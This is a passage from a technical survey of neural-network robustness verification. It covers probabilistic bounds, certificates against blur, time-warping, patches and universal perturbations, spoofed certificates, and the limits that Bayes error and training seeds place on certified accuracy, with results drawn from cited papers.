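Verifiers that assume a fully specified input distribution are much more developed. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) splits the input space into boxes and uses CROWN to bound the network on each. If the network is correct throughout a box, the program adds the box's probability to a lower bound on the probability of correct behaviour. If the network fails throughout the box, the program subtracts that probability from an upper bound. It then splits the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable.

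The one-input network that fails between 0.312 and 0.322 has a true failure probability of 0.5 per cent under uniform noise. Ten rounds of halving the input range show that this probability lies between 0.39 and 0.59 per cent. Unlike a range from random testing, these bounds are certain as long as the arithmetic is exact, but the published program does not allow for rounding.

Boetius and colleagues tested the program on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five uniformly distributed inputs. An earlier program, ProVe_SLR, had already calculated exactly how often each network violates a safety rule.

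| Network | Range after 10 seconds | Range after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The program needs a formula for the probability of any box. It handles correlated Gaussian inputs the same way as the ellipsoid, with a linear layer that turns independent noise into correlated noise. It can also use a Bayesian network, which gives the distribution of each variable in terms of some of the others. The team fitted one to US census data and checked whether networks that predict income treat men and women alike. Each check took less than 30 minutes with up to seven variables, such as age, education and working hours, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

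The number of inputs limits the method more than the number of neurons does. The method took about as long on four-input networks with ten neurons as on those with 10,000, although Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated. The problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, whereas ordinary verification only has to determine whether a solution exists.

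Choosing better splits can speed up verification. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rotates the boxes so that their sides line up with the directions in which correlated Gaussian noise varies independently. It decides where to split them by fitting a decision tree to points sampled near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The paper reports speeds up to ten times those of basic branch and bound.

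Another approach computes guaranteed bounds on the whole distribution of a network's output instead of one failure probability. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) divide the input box into regions where a ReLU network is linear and integrate the input distribution over each. They tested the method on small networks for the iris, wine and diabetes datasets. In places, estimates from large random samples fell outside the guaranteed bounds. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method also suits problems with few inputs.

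### When the assumed dependence fails

A bound that uses correlation is only as reliable as the assumed correlation. Suppose a developer assumes that the 784 changes are independent and sets a limit of 87σ on the rise in the score, expecting noise to exceed it once in 1,000 draws. If every pair of changes actually has a correlation of 0.01, noise exceeds the limit in 15 per cent of draws, and at a correlation of 0.1 in 36 per cent.

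Correlations this small are hard to rule out. A covariance matrix for 784 inputs has 307,720 distinct entries, and an estimate from a few hundred images cannot determine the ellipsoid, because some directions would appear to have no variation. A new camera or a different factory can also change the correlations after a developer has measured them.

An attacker may not have to change the inputs together. Changing the lamp's brightness leaves the four-pixel classifier's margin at 0.6, but an attacker who can change each pixel separately by up to 0.35 can darken the bottom-left pixel to 0.45 and brighten the top-right one to 0.55. This reduces the margin to −0.1, and a proof that covers only changes in the lamp's brightness does not apply to the resulting image.

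A guarantee that allows for every possible dependence between inputs can still fail against an attacker. In the example with two inputs, the guarantee of at least 90 per cent holds however the inputs vary together, but it relies on each input exceeding 1 only 5 per cent of the time. An attacker can make the network fail every time by always setting both inputs to 3.

A developer who expects both correlated noise and deliberate attacks can certify the network separately over an ellipsoid for the noise and a box for the attacks. If both proofs succeed, they cover every input in either set. Certifying only the overlap is easier, but it leaves out attacks that break the usual correlations and noise that falls outside the box.

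## Does robustness to independent noise carry over to other changes?

A certificate over a box covers a blurred, shifted or rotated image only if that image lies inside the box. Suppose a photograph has a sharp edge between white pixels (brightness 1) and black pixels (brightness 0). If a moving camera blurs the picture across the edge, so that each pixel becomes the average of itself and the pixels on either side, the last white pixel before the edge drops from 1 to 2/3. A box of radius 8/255 allows a drop of only about 0.031, less than a tenth of that change, so the certificate does not cover the blurred image.

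Certifying robustness to changes such as blur requires a different perturbation set. This set can be easier to verify than a box, because one number may be enough to describe a blur's strength, while independent noise needs a number for every pixel.

### Putting the blur in front of the network

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. The same small table of weights, called a kernel, applies everywhere in the image. As Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, explain, the weights usually add up to 1, which preserves the picture's brightness. If x is the original image and b the fully blurred one, the image with blur of strength z is

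x + z(b − x), where z runs from 0 to 1.

Since x and b are fixed, this is an affine function of z, so a verifier can treat it as an extra layer in front of the network. The enlarged network has a single input, z, and its perturbation set is the interval from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose four pixels in a row have brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the margin is m = 0.1 + x2 − x3. Full three-pixel blur lowers both middle pixels to 0.6.

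| Perturbation set | Middle pixels | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Blur of any strength from 0 to 1 | Fall together from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Smallest box around the blurred rows | Each varies separately from 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Each pixel takes any value found in its neighbourhood | Each varies separately from 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.5 |

In 2022, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed proposed the method in the last row. It covers every three-pixel kernel whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, but its intervals are very wide. When Brückner and Lomuscio tried it on 197 problems from four groups of image classifiers, it certified none of them, even with the smallest kernel, 3×3.

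Their own method certified many of the same networks. It also settled every problem on ResNet18, a classifier with 11.7 million parameters, because the verifier had only one input to split. The next table gives results for the largest kernel, 9×9, at full strength, where every image without a certificate has a counterexample.

| Change | MNIST networks, certified out of 45 | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, certified out of 50 |
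|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 43 | 40 |
| Motion blur at 90° | 36 | 17 |
| Motion blur at 0° | 26 | 19 |
| Motion blur at 45° | 16 | 17 |
| Motion blur at 135° | 13 | 21 |
| Box blur (equal weights) | 9 | 10 |

Robustness to one of these changes poorly predicts robustness to another. The MNIST networks withstood motion blur at 90 degrees almost three times as often as at 135 degrees. These changes are severe because a 9×9 kernel covers about a tenth of an MNIST image. With the same kernel at a fifth of full strength, 45 or 46 of the 50 ResNet18 images were certified for most kinds of change.

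### Audio, heart signals and time-warping

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes VeriS, which applies the same construction to speech and electrocardiograms as well as images. Filters that remove high or low frequencies or add an echo work like blur, so one affine layer is enough to represent them.

Time-warping needs more layers. It speeds up parts of a signal and slows down others, so each new reading comes from a position between two old ones. A reading at position 2.3, for example, takes 70 per cent of its value from the second original reading and 30 per cent from the third. In general, if the new position is p, the weight on original reading j is

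max(0, 1 − |a|), where a = p − j.

The input z controls how far the positions move. Verifiers handle absolute values badly, so VeriS rewrites the weight using only ReLUs:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)).

This takes three ReLUs for every pair of positions. For a speech recording with 4,000 readings, it adds 3 × 4,000², or 48 million, ReLUs to a network of about 41,000 neurons.

| Change | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
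|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and motion blur | 3,564 | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |
| Time-warping | 1,944 | 947 | 0 | 997 |

In total, VeriS solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems, or 78 per cent. Without the rewriting and some merging of layers, the verifiers solved none of the time-warping problems.

The VeriS team takes the lack of time-warping counterexamples as a sign that these changes preserve the signal's structure. That is plausible for the 947 proved cases, but more than half the problems remain unsolved. Because z is a single number, it would take little compute to look for failures in the unsolved problems by running each network at a thousand values of z.

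Each proof covers one pattern of change at varying strength. Proofs for horizontal blur and for blur at 45 degrees do not cover blur at 30 degrees, so a developer has to choose the patterns in advance.

### Camera movement and rotation

VeriS's developers also tried the neighbourhood method on their 3,564 filter and blur problems. It proved none of them, and all 3,546 counterexamples it found were spurious, because no permitted filter or blur produces them. This comparison exaggerates how much precision is lost by treating pixels separately, because for a single known blur, the smallest box around the blurred images is much narrower than the neighbourhood intervals.

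MetaRoom, a set of problems in the 2026 verification competition, uses boxes of this narrower kind. Its classifiers recognise 20 kinds of indoor object while a robot's camera moves slightly. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers project a detailed three-dimensional scan onto the camera's image and give the verifier each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. A movement described by one number becomes a box with 5,376 intervals. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. They are probably this small partly because the boxes are loose. Another reason may be that a pixel's colour can jump when a different point in the scan becomes the nearest to the camera.

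A convex hull fits the changed images more closely than a box, but it can still contain an image of another class. Suppose a classifier has to recognise a capital I that leans by up to 20 degrees either way. The hull of the rotated images contains every weighted average of them, including an equal mixture of a left-leaning and a right-leaning I, which looks like a faint X. A classifier that correctly classifies this mixture as an X will fail verification over the hull, even if it recognises the I at every angle. The smallest box has the same problem because it contains the hull.

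Keeping the angle as the network's input avoids the mixture, but rotation is harder to encode than blur. As an image turns, a pixel may brighten while a stroke passes over it and then darken again, so its value is not an affine function of the angle. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues enclosed each pixel's value between two linear functions of the transformation's parameters, much as a verifier encloses a ReLU between two lines. Splitting the range of angles narrows the gap between the two functions.

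Some changes have no convenient formula, so a developer can instead train a generative model to produce changed images and feed them to the classifier. One set of competition problems does this for slanted handwriting. According to Ladner and colleagues, the generator takes an original digit and a short list of numbers describing the change, and the verifier checks a ball of such lists. Another set joins an image generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings.

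The proof covers every image the generator produces from the permitted inputs, but not real slanted digits or runway scenes that the generator cannot reproduce. Measuring how often the generator fails to reproduce such images requires comparing its output with real images, which the verifier does not do.

### Noise and blur together

Two separate certificates do not cover an input that undergoes both changes. In the row of four pixels, suppose the margin is x2 − 0.55. Noise of up to 0.1 can lower it to 0.15, and full blur can lower it to 0.05, so neither change alone alters the prediction. Blur followed by noise can reduce the second pixel to 0.5, which lowers the margin to −0.05 and changes the prediction.

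*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriDou to check such combinations. VeriDou gives each kernel entry its own variable, so the blur can change shape and direction as well as strength. A second set of variables adds independent noise to the pixels. The team ran 14,340 problems on five groups of networks, using three verifiers.

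In the main comparison, noise alone produced counterexamples in 0 to 20 per cent of cases. Noise combined with blur produced them in 65 to 99 per cent of cases on four groups and in 24 per cent on the fifth, Oval21. The table lists these combined figures beside results from a separate test of how much each component contributes, in which kernel entries could change by up to 0.1.

| Networks | Noise up to 0.01 | Noise up to 0.01, with blur | Noise up to 0.04, with blur | Main comparison, noise with blur |
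|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval21 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| MNIST-FC | 5% | 21% | 33% | 75% |
| Sri-ResNet-A | 20% | 49% | 61% | 65% |
| CIFAR100 | 0% | 85% | 88% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | 20% | 70% | 75% | 99% |

Some increase in the rate was inevitable. VeriDou's set reduces to plain noise when all the kernel variables are zero, so at the same noise limit the combined set contains the whole noise set and all its counterexamples. A higher rate therefore doesn't establish that a network handles noise well but generalises badly. The size of the increase is more informative. On CIFAR100, the rate rose from 0 to 85 per cent at the same noise level.

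The main comparison may not use the same noise level throughout. Duong and colleagues give 0.04 as their noise limit, but their figures for noise alone match those for 0.01 in the separate test. If the combined problems used 0.04, stronger noise could account for part of the difference. There are no results for 0.04 noise alone to show how large a part.

To make the comparison fairer, the team counted only counterexamples with an LPIPS distance of at most 0.4 from the original. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing the activations they produce in a trained image network. The filter removes the most distorted pictures but does not make the sets equally large. If weak noise never took an image beyond a distance of 0.1, for example, the combined set could still include images up to four times as far from the original.

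The containment argument also fails once counterexamples are filtered. A verifier usually stops at the first counterexample it finds. For the combined set, this might be a heavily distorted picture that the filter discards, even though the set also contains a mildly noisy one that would pass. Filtered counts could therefore be lower for the combined set than for noise alone, although the reported counts are higher.

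### Is it still blur?

VeriDou's kernels need not behave like blur. In one example, a five-pixel line of blur can point in any direction from 0 to 45 degrees. Eleven kernel entries lie under the possible lines, and each can vary separately from 0 to 0.2. A real five-pixel blur uses five entries of 0.2, which add up to 1. If all eleven entries reach 0.2, they add up to 2.2, and VeriDou's definition adds 1 at the centre to represent the original image, for a total of 3.2. The brightness of a uniform grey area would then rise from 0.25 to 0.8.

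The same example may also leave out real blur. Full blur reduces the weight on a pixel's own value from 1 to 0.2, so the central variable has to be −0.8, but its permitted range is 0 to 0.2. Duong and colleagues prove that freely varying kernels include all the simpler, one-variable blurs, but in the proof they choose the value each variable needs without checking that it lies within its range.

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* anticipated this difficulty. It uses a single variable partly because separate ones may violate conditions such as weights adding up to 1, which could produce spurious counterexamples. One remedy is to let each variable mix in a shifted copy of the image and remove the same amount of the original:

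x + Σzⱼ(sⱼ − x), with each zⱼ ≥ 0 and Σzⱼ ≤ 1,

where the sⱼ are the shifted copies. The weights then always add up to 1 and never become negative. The condition on the total cuts off part of the box, so the verifier has to handle one constraint beyond the usual intervals.

Without the kernel weights behind VeriDou's counterexamples, it is hard to tell how many are blurred pictures and how many are mainly brighter ones. This uncertainty also affects the paper's claim that networks fail at blur angles between the standard ones. For angles from 0 to 30 degrees, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 48 of 270 problems when it checked only a few fixed angles, and in 136 when the kernel entries varied freely. The extra failures might come from intermediate angles or from kernels that do not represent motion blur at any angle.

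The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* reports that, for horizontal blur, α,β-CROWN could certify 56.3 per cent of problems with one-variable blur, 45 per cent with free kernels and no noise, and 16.7 per cent with free kernels and noise on every pixel. Most of the fall came from adding the noise.

Training against noise may help with combined changes, but the evidence is mixed. Duong and colleagues attribute Oval21's low rate of counterexamples to robust training. Sri-ResNet-A also had adversarial training, according to Brückner and Lomuscio, but 65 per cent of its combined problems had counterexamples.

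### Patches

A sticker changes a few neighbouring pixels a lot, whereas box noise changes every pixel a little. A proof for one does not usually cover the other. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide an image into separate 2×2 squares and let an attacker change up to k of them, each by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. They enclose all these attacks in one convex set:

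Σ‖δg‖ ≤ kε,

where ‖δg‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change in square g. If k is 1, this set is the convex hull of the permitted attacks, apart from the limits on brightness. For larger k, it also lets the attacker spend the whole allowance on one square, which makes the bound looser.

The team compared this set with an ordinary ℓ2 ball, bounding the network the same way for both, and with three older verifiers. These are the shares of 100 MNIST images certified for k = 1.

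| Network | ε | Patch set | ℓ2 ball | Best older verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 20, ordinary training | 0.02 | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| Two hidden layers of 20, adversarial training | 0.10 | 91% | 70% | 70% |
| Three hidden layers of 100, ordinary training | 0.02 | 69% | 59% | 84% |
| Three hidden layers of 100, adversarial training | 0.30 | 69% | 69% | 4% |

Using a perturbation set that follows the shape of the patches helped on two of the four networks and made no difference on the other two. On the third network, two older verifiers did better despite using a less suitable set, probably because they bound the network more tightly.

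These proofs are also weaker than a full certificate against stickers. Each rules out only one chosen wrong class. With ε = 0.10, all four pixels in a square can each change by only 0.05, which is a faint mark rather than an opaque sticker. A 2×2 sticker that does not line up with the grid can touch four squares, so k would have to be at least 4 to cover it.

### One change shared by many inputs

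Certifying each image separately is too pessimistic when the same perturbation affects every image. Dirt on a lens is one example. Another is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern chosen to fool the network on as many inputs as possible, which an attacker might use if they cannot compute a new perturbation for each input.

Suppose two images have margins of 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, where the shared change δ can be anything from −1 to 1. The first image fails when δ is below −0.5 and the second when it is above 0.5, so checking each image separately certifies neither. But for every value of δ, the network gets at least one of them right.

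Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that separate checks can never prove this. Their verifier, RACoon, first bounds each image's margin from below with a linear function of δ. It then looks for the δ that minimizes the larger of the two bounds. If this minimum is positive, every shared change leaves at least one image correctly classified. In the example, the minimum is 0.5, at δ = 0. RACoon also adjusts the slopes of its ReLU bounds for all the images together, because the best slopes for one image alone may not be the best for the joint problem.

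Training can use the same distinction. For any network,

max over u of the average loss ≤ average of the maximum loss over u,

where u is the perturbation. On the left, one u applies to every image, while on the right each image gets its own worst u. Ordinary certified training tries to reduce the right-hand side, which costs more accuracy than universal perturbations require.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, instead train the network on each image using small boxes around perturbations that fool it on other images in the same batch. They leave out the perturbation designed for the image itself, since one that harms a single image has little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered images was up to 10.3 per cent higher than with earlier certified training. Their method certified 35.62 per cent accuracy under a shared perturbation,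 compared with 1.51 per cent for training on universal attacks. These guarantees do not hold if an attacker can tailor the perturbation to each input.

### Attackers who ignore the set

An attacker has no reason to stay inside a certified set, and outside it needs only one harmful change that nobody certified.

A system in use computes its certificate for the input it receives, which may already be altered. The four-pixel classifier from the first section certifies its original vertical stroke for changes of less than 0.3 per pixel. If an attacker moves the stroke to the right-hand column, the classifier wrongly labels it "horizontal" with a margin of 0.6, and this label is also certified for changes of less than 0.3 per pixel. Users therefore can't tell from the size of the certificate which picture is the original.

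In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed that attackers could do this deliberately to real image classifiers. Their Shadow Attack makes large but smooth changes, like shadows or tints, that look natural to a person. It searches for an image that the network misclassifies and that is far from the boundary with any other class. The system then returns a wrong answer with a valid certificate, which the researchers called a "spoofed" certificate.

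Altered inputs might tend to have smaller certificates, since many attacks stop just across a class boundary, but Cullen and colleagues treat this only as a rule of thumb. An attacker who wants a large certificate can move the input further past the boundary. Cullen and colleagues also warn that users who trust the word "guarantee" may drop other security measures.

The certificate still protects against an attacker who can make only limited changes. Suppose the received input has certified radius R, and the attacker changed the original by less than R. The original is then inside the certified ball, so the network gives both inputs the same answer, although it may have been wrong about the original. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers whose changes are known to be within the certified bound.

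The same reasoning shows how far an attacker must go to spoof a certificate. If the original and altered inputs get different answers, their certified balls cannot overlap, because an input in both would need two answers. Their distance apart must therefore satisfy

d ≥ R(original) + R(altered).

In the four-pixel example, this is 0.6 ≥ 0.3 + 0.3. If a system rejects every input whose certified radius is below 8/255, an attacker who starts from an image with a radius of 8/255 must change at least one colour value by 16/255 or more. Rejecting uncertified inputs can therefore double the change an attacker needs. However, the system also rejects many unaltered images, because even the best networks lack certificates for a large share of them.

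The system cannot measure d because it does not have the original, so the attacker has to be limited in some other way, such as by restricting access to the camera. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip the certified region and search beyond it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The reply also depends on distance being the same in both directions, which is not true of blur. If a system receives a blurred photograph and certifies it against further blur, the proof covers blurrier pictures but not the sharp original. The layers that Brückner and Lomuscio place in front of a network contain the original image as fixed numbers, so a developer can use them on a test set but not on an input whose original is unknown. A certificate for the received photograph would have to cover every sharp picture that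 could have produced it.

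## Can the set be too large, and who chooses its size?

If a perturbation set is too large, it includes inputs whose correct answer has changed, like the horizontal stroke in the four-pixel example. This can also happen with real images.

### Digits that change inside the box

MNIST images have white strokes (brightness 1) on a black background (0), with few shades of grey. A box of radius 0.4 lets the strokes fade to 0.6 and the background brighten to 0.4, so parts of a digit can almost vanish and faint new strokes can appear. A program that rounds every pixel to black or white would undo these changes, but a person may read the altered image as a different digit.

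In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and four colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of 100 test images, a program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other classes to find the closest match. It then used that match as a guide for altering the test image within the box. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images. The table shows how often at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

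| Radius | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The team then tested a network that another group had certified on 87 per cent of MNIST test images at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures for that radius, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the pictures altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the wrong answer for these pictures.

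Training for robustness made the problem worse. On pictures altered within radius 0.3 so that their correct label changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 33 per cent of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never agreed with them. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but the team proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. With a perfect measure, two images of the same class would always be closer together than two images of different classes, so one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any new image by finding the nearest example.

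For photographs, the usual radii are probably small enough to avoid most of these cases. Tramèr's team cites earlier work in which a pattern of strength 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. Both are well above 8/255, the larger of the two radii that verifiers commonly use for CIFAR-10. But even a small box can contain such cases if the original image is ambiguous.

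### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

When a small change turns an ambiguous 0 into something that looks more like a 6, a good network may change its answer. A verifier then reports a counterexample, and the network looks less robust than it is. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this happens by running α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at radii 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03.

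The team judged the counterexamples with a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counted as plausible if about 30 per cent of the panel chose it. If the network's new label for the altered picture was plausible, the team counted the counterexample as a false positive. There were 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples for MNIST (5.7 per cent) and 75 among 2,231 for CIFAR-10 (3.4 per cent).

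The panel was not very accurate. The researchers checked the counterexamples for one network from each dataset themselves and found 79 false positives among 695 for MNIST (11.4 per cent) and 35 among 615 for CIFAR-10 (5.7 per cent). The panel had missed 44 of the 79 for MNIST. Still, most of the counterexamples were real mistakes.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser requirement, which let the network give any label that the panel found plausible for the original image. α,β-CROWN could then prove 1,682 MNIST cases, up from 1,572. However, if several classifiers on the panel share a mistake, the network can make the same mistake and still meet the requirement.

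### A limit on certified accuracy

Large boxes can also make high certified accuracy impossible. Suppose a classifier sorts grey patches into "dark" (brightness below 0.5) and "light", and brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A perfect classifier checks which side of 0.5 the value is on. But at radius 0.1, a dark patch of 0.45 and a light patch of 0.52 both have 0.5 in their boxes. A classifier gives only one answer at 0.5, so it can't be certified correct on both patches. The same conflict rules out correct certificates on at least 0.2 of the brightness range, so no classifier's certified accuracy can exceed 80 per cent.

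*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) estimated this limit for real data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun spread each class's distribution over the perturbation set, which makes the classes overlap more, and derived a limit from the larger Bayes error. The limit therefore falls as the radius grows. For CIFAR-10, it was 67.49 per cent, while the best certified accuracy had risen from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023. These figures appear to be for radius 2/255, at which one of the 2026 competition networks reached 66.04 per cent.

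The 67.49 per cent is an estimate, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. It also applies to that whole distribution, so a network can exceed it on a finite test set. If the test set contained only patches of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, a classifier could get certificates for all four at any radius below 0.3. Something similar probably explains how a network could reach 87 per cent on MNIST at radius 0.4, since the test set contained none of the altered digits. The wide CIFAR-10 network from the competition might also exceed the estimated limit, because its true figure could be as high as 74.61 per cent.

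The limit rises if the classifier must be right on most of each box instead of all of it. If the patch classifier must be right on only 90 per cent of each box, patches need to be only 0.08 from the dividing line, and the limit becomes 84 per cent. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relates this kind of limit to the one for full robustness over a much smaller set.

### One radius for every input

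A single radius rarely suits every input. If a patch counts as light at a brightness of 0.5, a patch at 0.45 becomes light after an increase of 0.05, while a patch at 0.1 stays dark until the increase reaches 0.4. A radius of 0.1 is too large for the first patch and leaves out many harmless changes to the second.

The largest radius at which a network is robust also varies between inputs. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, calls this the critical radius and measures it for 12 MNIST networks, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. The radii ranged from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. A proof of robustness at one radius holds at every smaller one, and a counterexample holds at every larger one, so a binary search can find the critical radius without checking all 200 values. The search still took almost two hours per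 training image, with two verification runs in parallel.

The choice of radius can determine which network looks better. These are the shares of correctly classified training images on which two of the networks were robust:

| Radius | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

Reporting only one row would give a misleading picture of the two networks. The full distribution of critical radii shows the result at every radius.

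For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. If they do follow it, an average and a spread would be enough to describe a network's robustness at any radius. But with about 100 images per network, the statistical test could easily miss a moderate departure from this pattern. Most networks trained against attacks also did not follow it.

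The networks also differed in which images were fragile. The average rank correlation between two networks' critical radii was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. The critical radius therefore depends on the network as well as the image, so it cannot measure how much the image can change before its correct answer changes.

### Boxes fitted to the network

Some researchers let the box extend further in some directions than in others. Li, Ji and colleagues illustrate this in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* with a classifier like the one for grey patches. For an input of 0.3, the largest symmetric interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5, but the classifier gives the same answer down to 0. Their program, Amoeba, gives every input coordinate separate limits for increases and decreases, and looks for the certifiable box with the greatest volume.

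As with the ellipsoids from randomised smoothing, volume can be a poor measure of a box's size. A box measuring 1 by 0.01 has the same area as one measuring 0.1 by 0.1, though its shorter side is only a tenth as long. *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the apothem, which in geometry is the distance from a regular polygon's centre to the middle of a side. It shows how to find the best box by this measure with repeated calls to a verifier, and the number of calls grows in proportion to the width of the input space. It also proves that no method of this kind can do the same for volume, even if the calls were instant. In a preliminary comparison on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the shortest side of its boxes was at least twice as long as in earlier work.

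The team also calculates an outer box, outside which the network's answer is certain to be different. *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (2026), an earlier paper by the team, found that the smallest outer box is much easier to compute than the largest inner one. The outer box is not always informative. For the four-pixel classifier, it contains every possible picture, because any brightness of a single pixel, apart from two extreme values, is compatible with the answer "vertical".

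These boxes describe what a network does, and a larger one is not necessarily better. The four-pixel classifier compares only the bottom-left and top-right pixels. A certifiable box around the vertical stroke can therefore let the other two take any brightness, while the bottom-left pixel falls almost to 0.5 and the top-right one rises almost to 0.5. This box contains a horizontal stroke with a top row of 0.2 and a bottom row of 0.8, which the classifier labels "vertical" with a margin of 0.6. The box is this large partly because the classifier ignores two pixels that it needs.

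Meaningless inputs can also have large certified boxes. Franco (2024) proved in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* that ReLU networks can have valid certificates for inputs far from the training data. This happens because a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any straight line. If the margin grows along that line, it can become arbitrarily large. The network's Lipschitz constant stays the same, so the certified radius grows with the margin.

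A developer can still use a fitted box to find faults, by searching it for inputs that should get a different answer. But the box cannot replace a requirement, which has to specify, regardless of what the network does, where the answer should stay the same.

### Luck in training

Comparisons at a fixed radius also depend on chance. The random seed used in training determines choices such as the network's initial weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and ten more to detect frost in images of Mars's surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, allowing up to five minutes per image.

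The last column of the table shows whether networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of results rose and fell exactly together.

| Data and radius | Average certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
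| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

Ordinary accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars Frost. Le and Cao compared the variation in certified results with the largest improvement in each of 11 papers on certified robustness. These improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The largest standard deviation on each dataset exceeded all 11 improvements, although on Mars Frost its difference from the 9.85-point improvement was not statistically significant.

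The MNIST figures make the differences between networks look larger than they are, because certified accuracy falls steeply at these radii. The average drops by 59 points between radius 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in critical radius, or one seventh of that radius. At a radius where nearly all the networks pass or nearly all fail, the same networks would look almost equally robust.

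The networks in this experiment also had ordinary training, whereas many of the 11 papers train networks specifically for certified robustness, which may make results more stable. Seeds cannot explain every improvement, because one of the papers, *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, enlarges the certificates of an already trained network and so compares the same network before and after.

When researchers train only one network with each of two methods, the difference between the results may come from the random seeds. If each result has a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a five-point improvement could easily be luck. With ten networks for each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 2.7 points. Testing at several radii would also show whether one method is better at all of them or only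 where the curve is steep.

None of this affects the certificates of a particular network. A developer could train ten networks and use the most robust one. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test data. Measuring the chosen network again on fresh images would remove the resulting bias. The high correlations suggest that the choice would still be a good one on fresh MNIST images, but on Mars Frost the best network might have scored highest mainly because of the particular test images.

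### Where the size comes from

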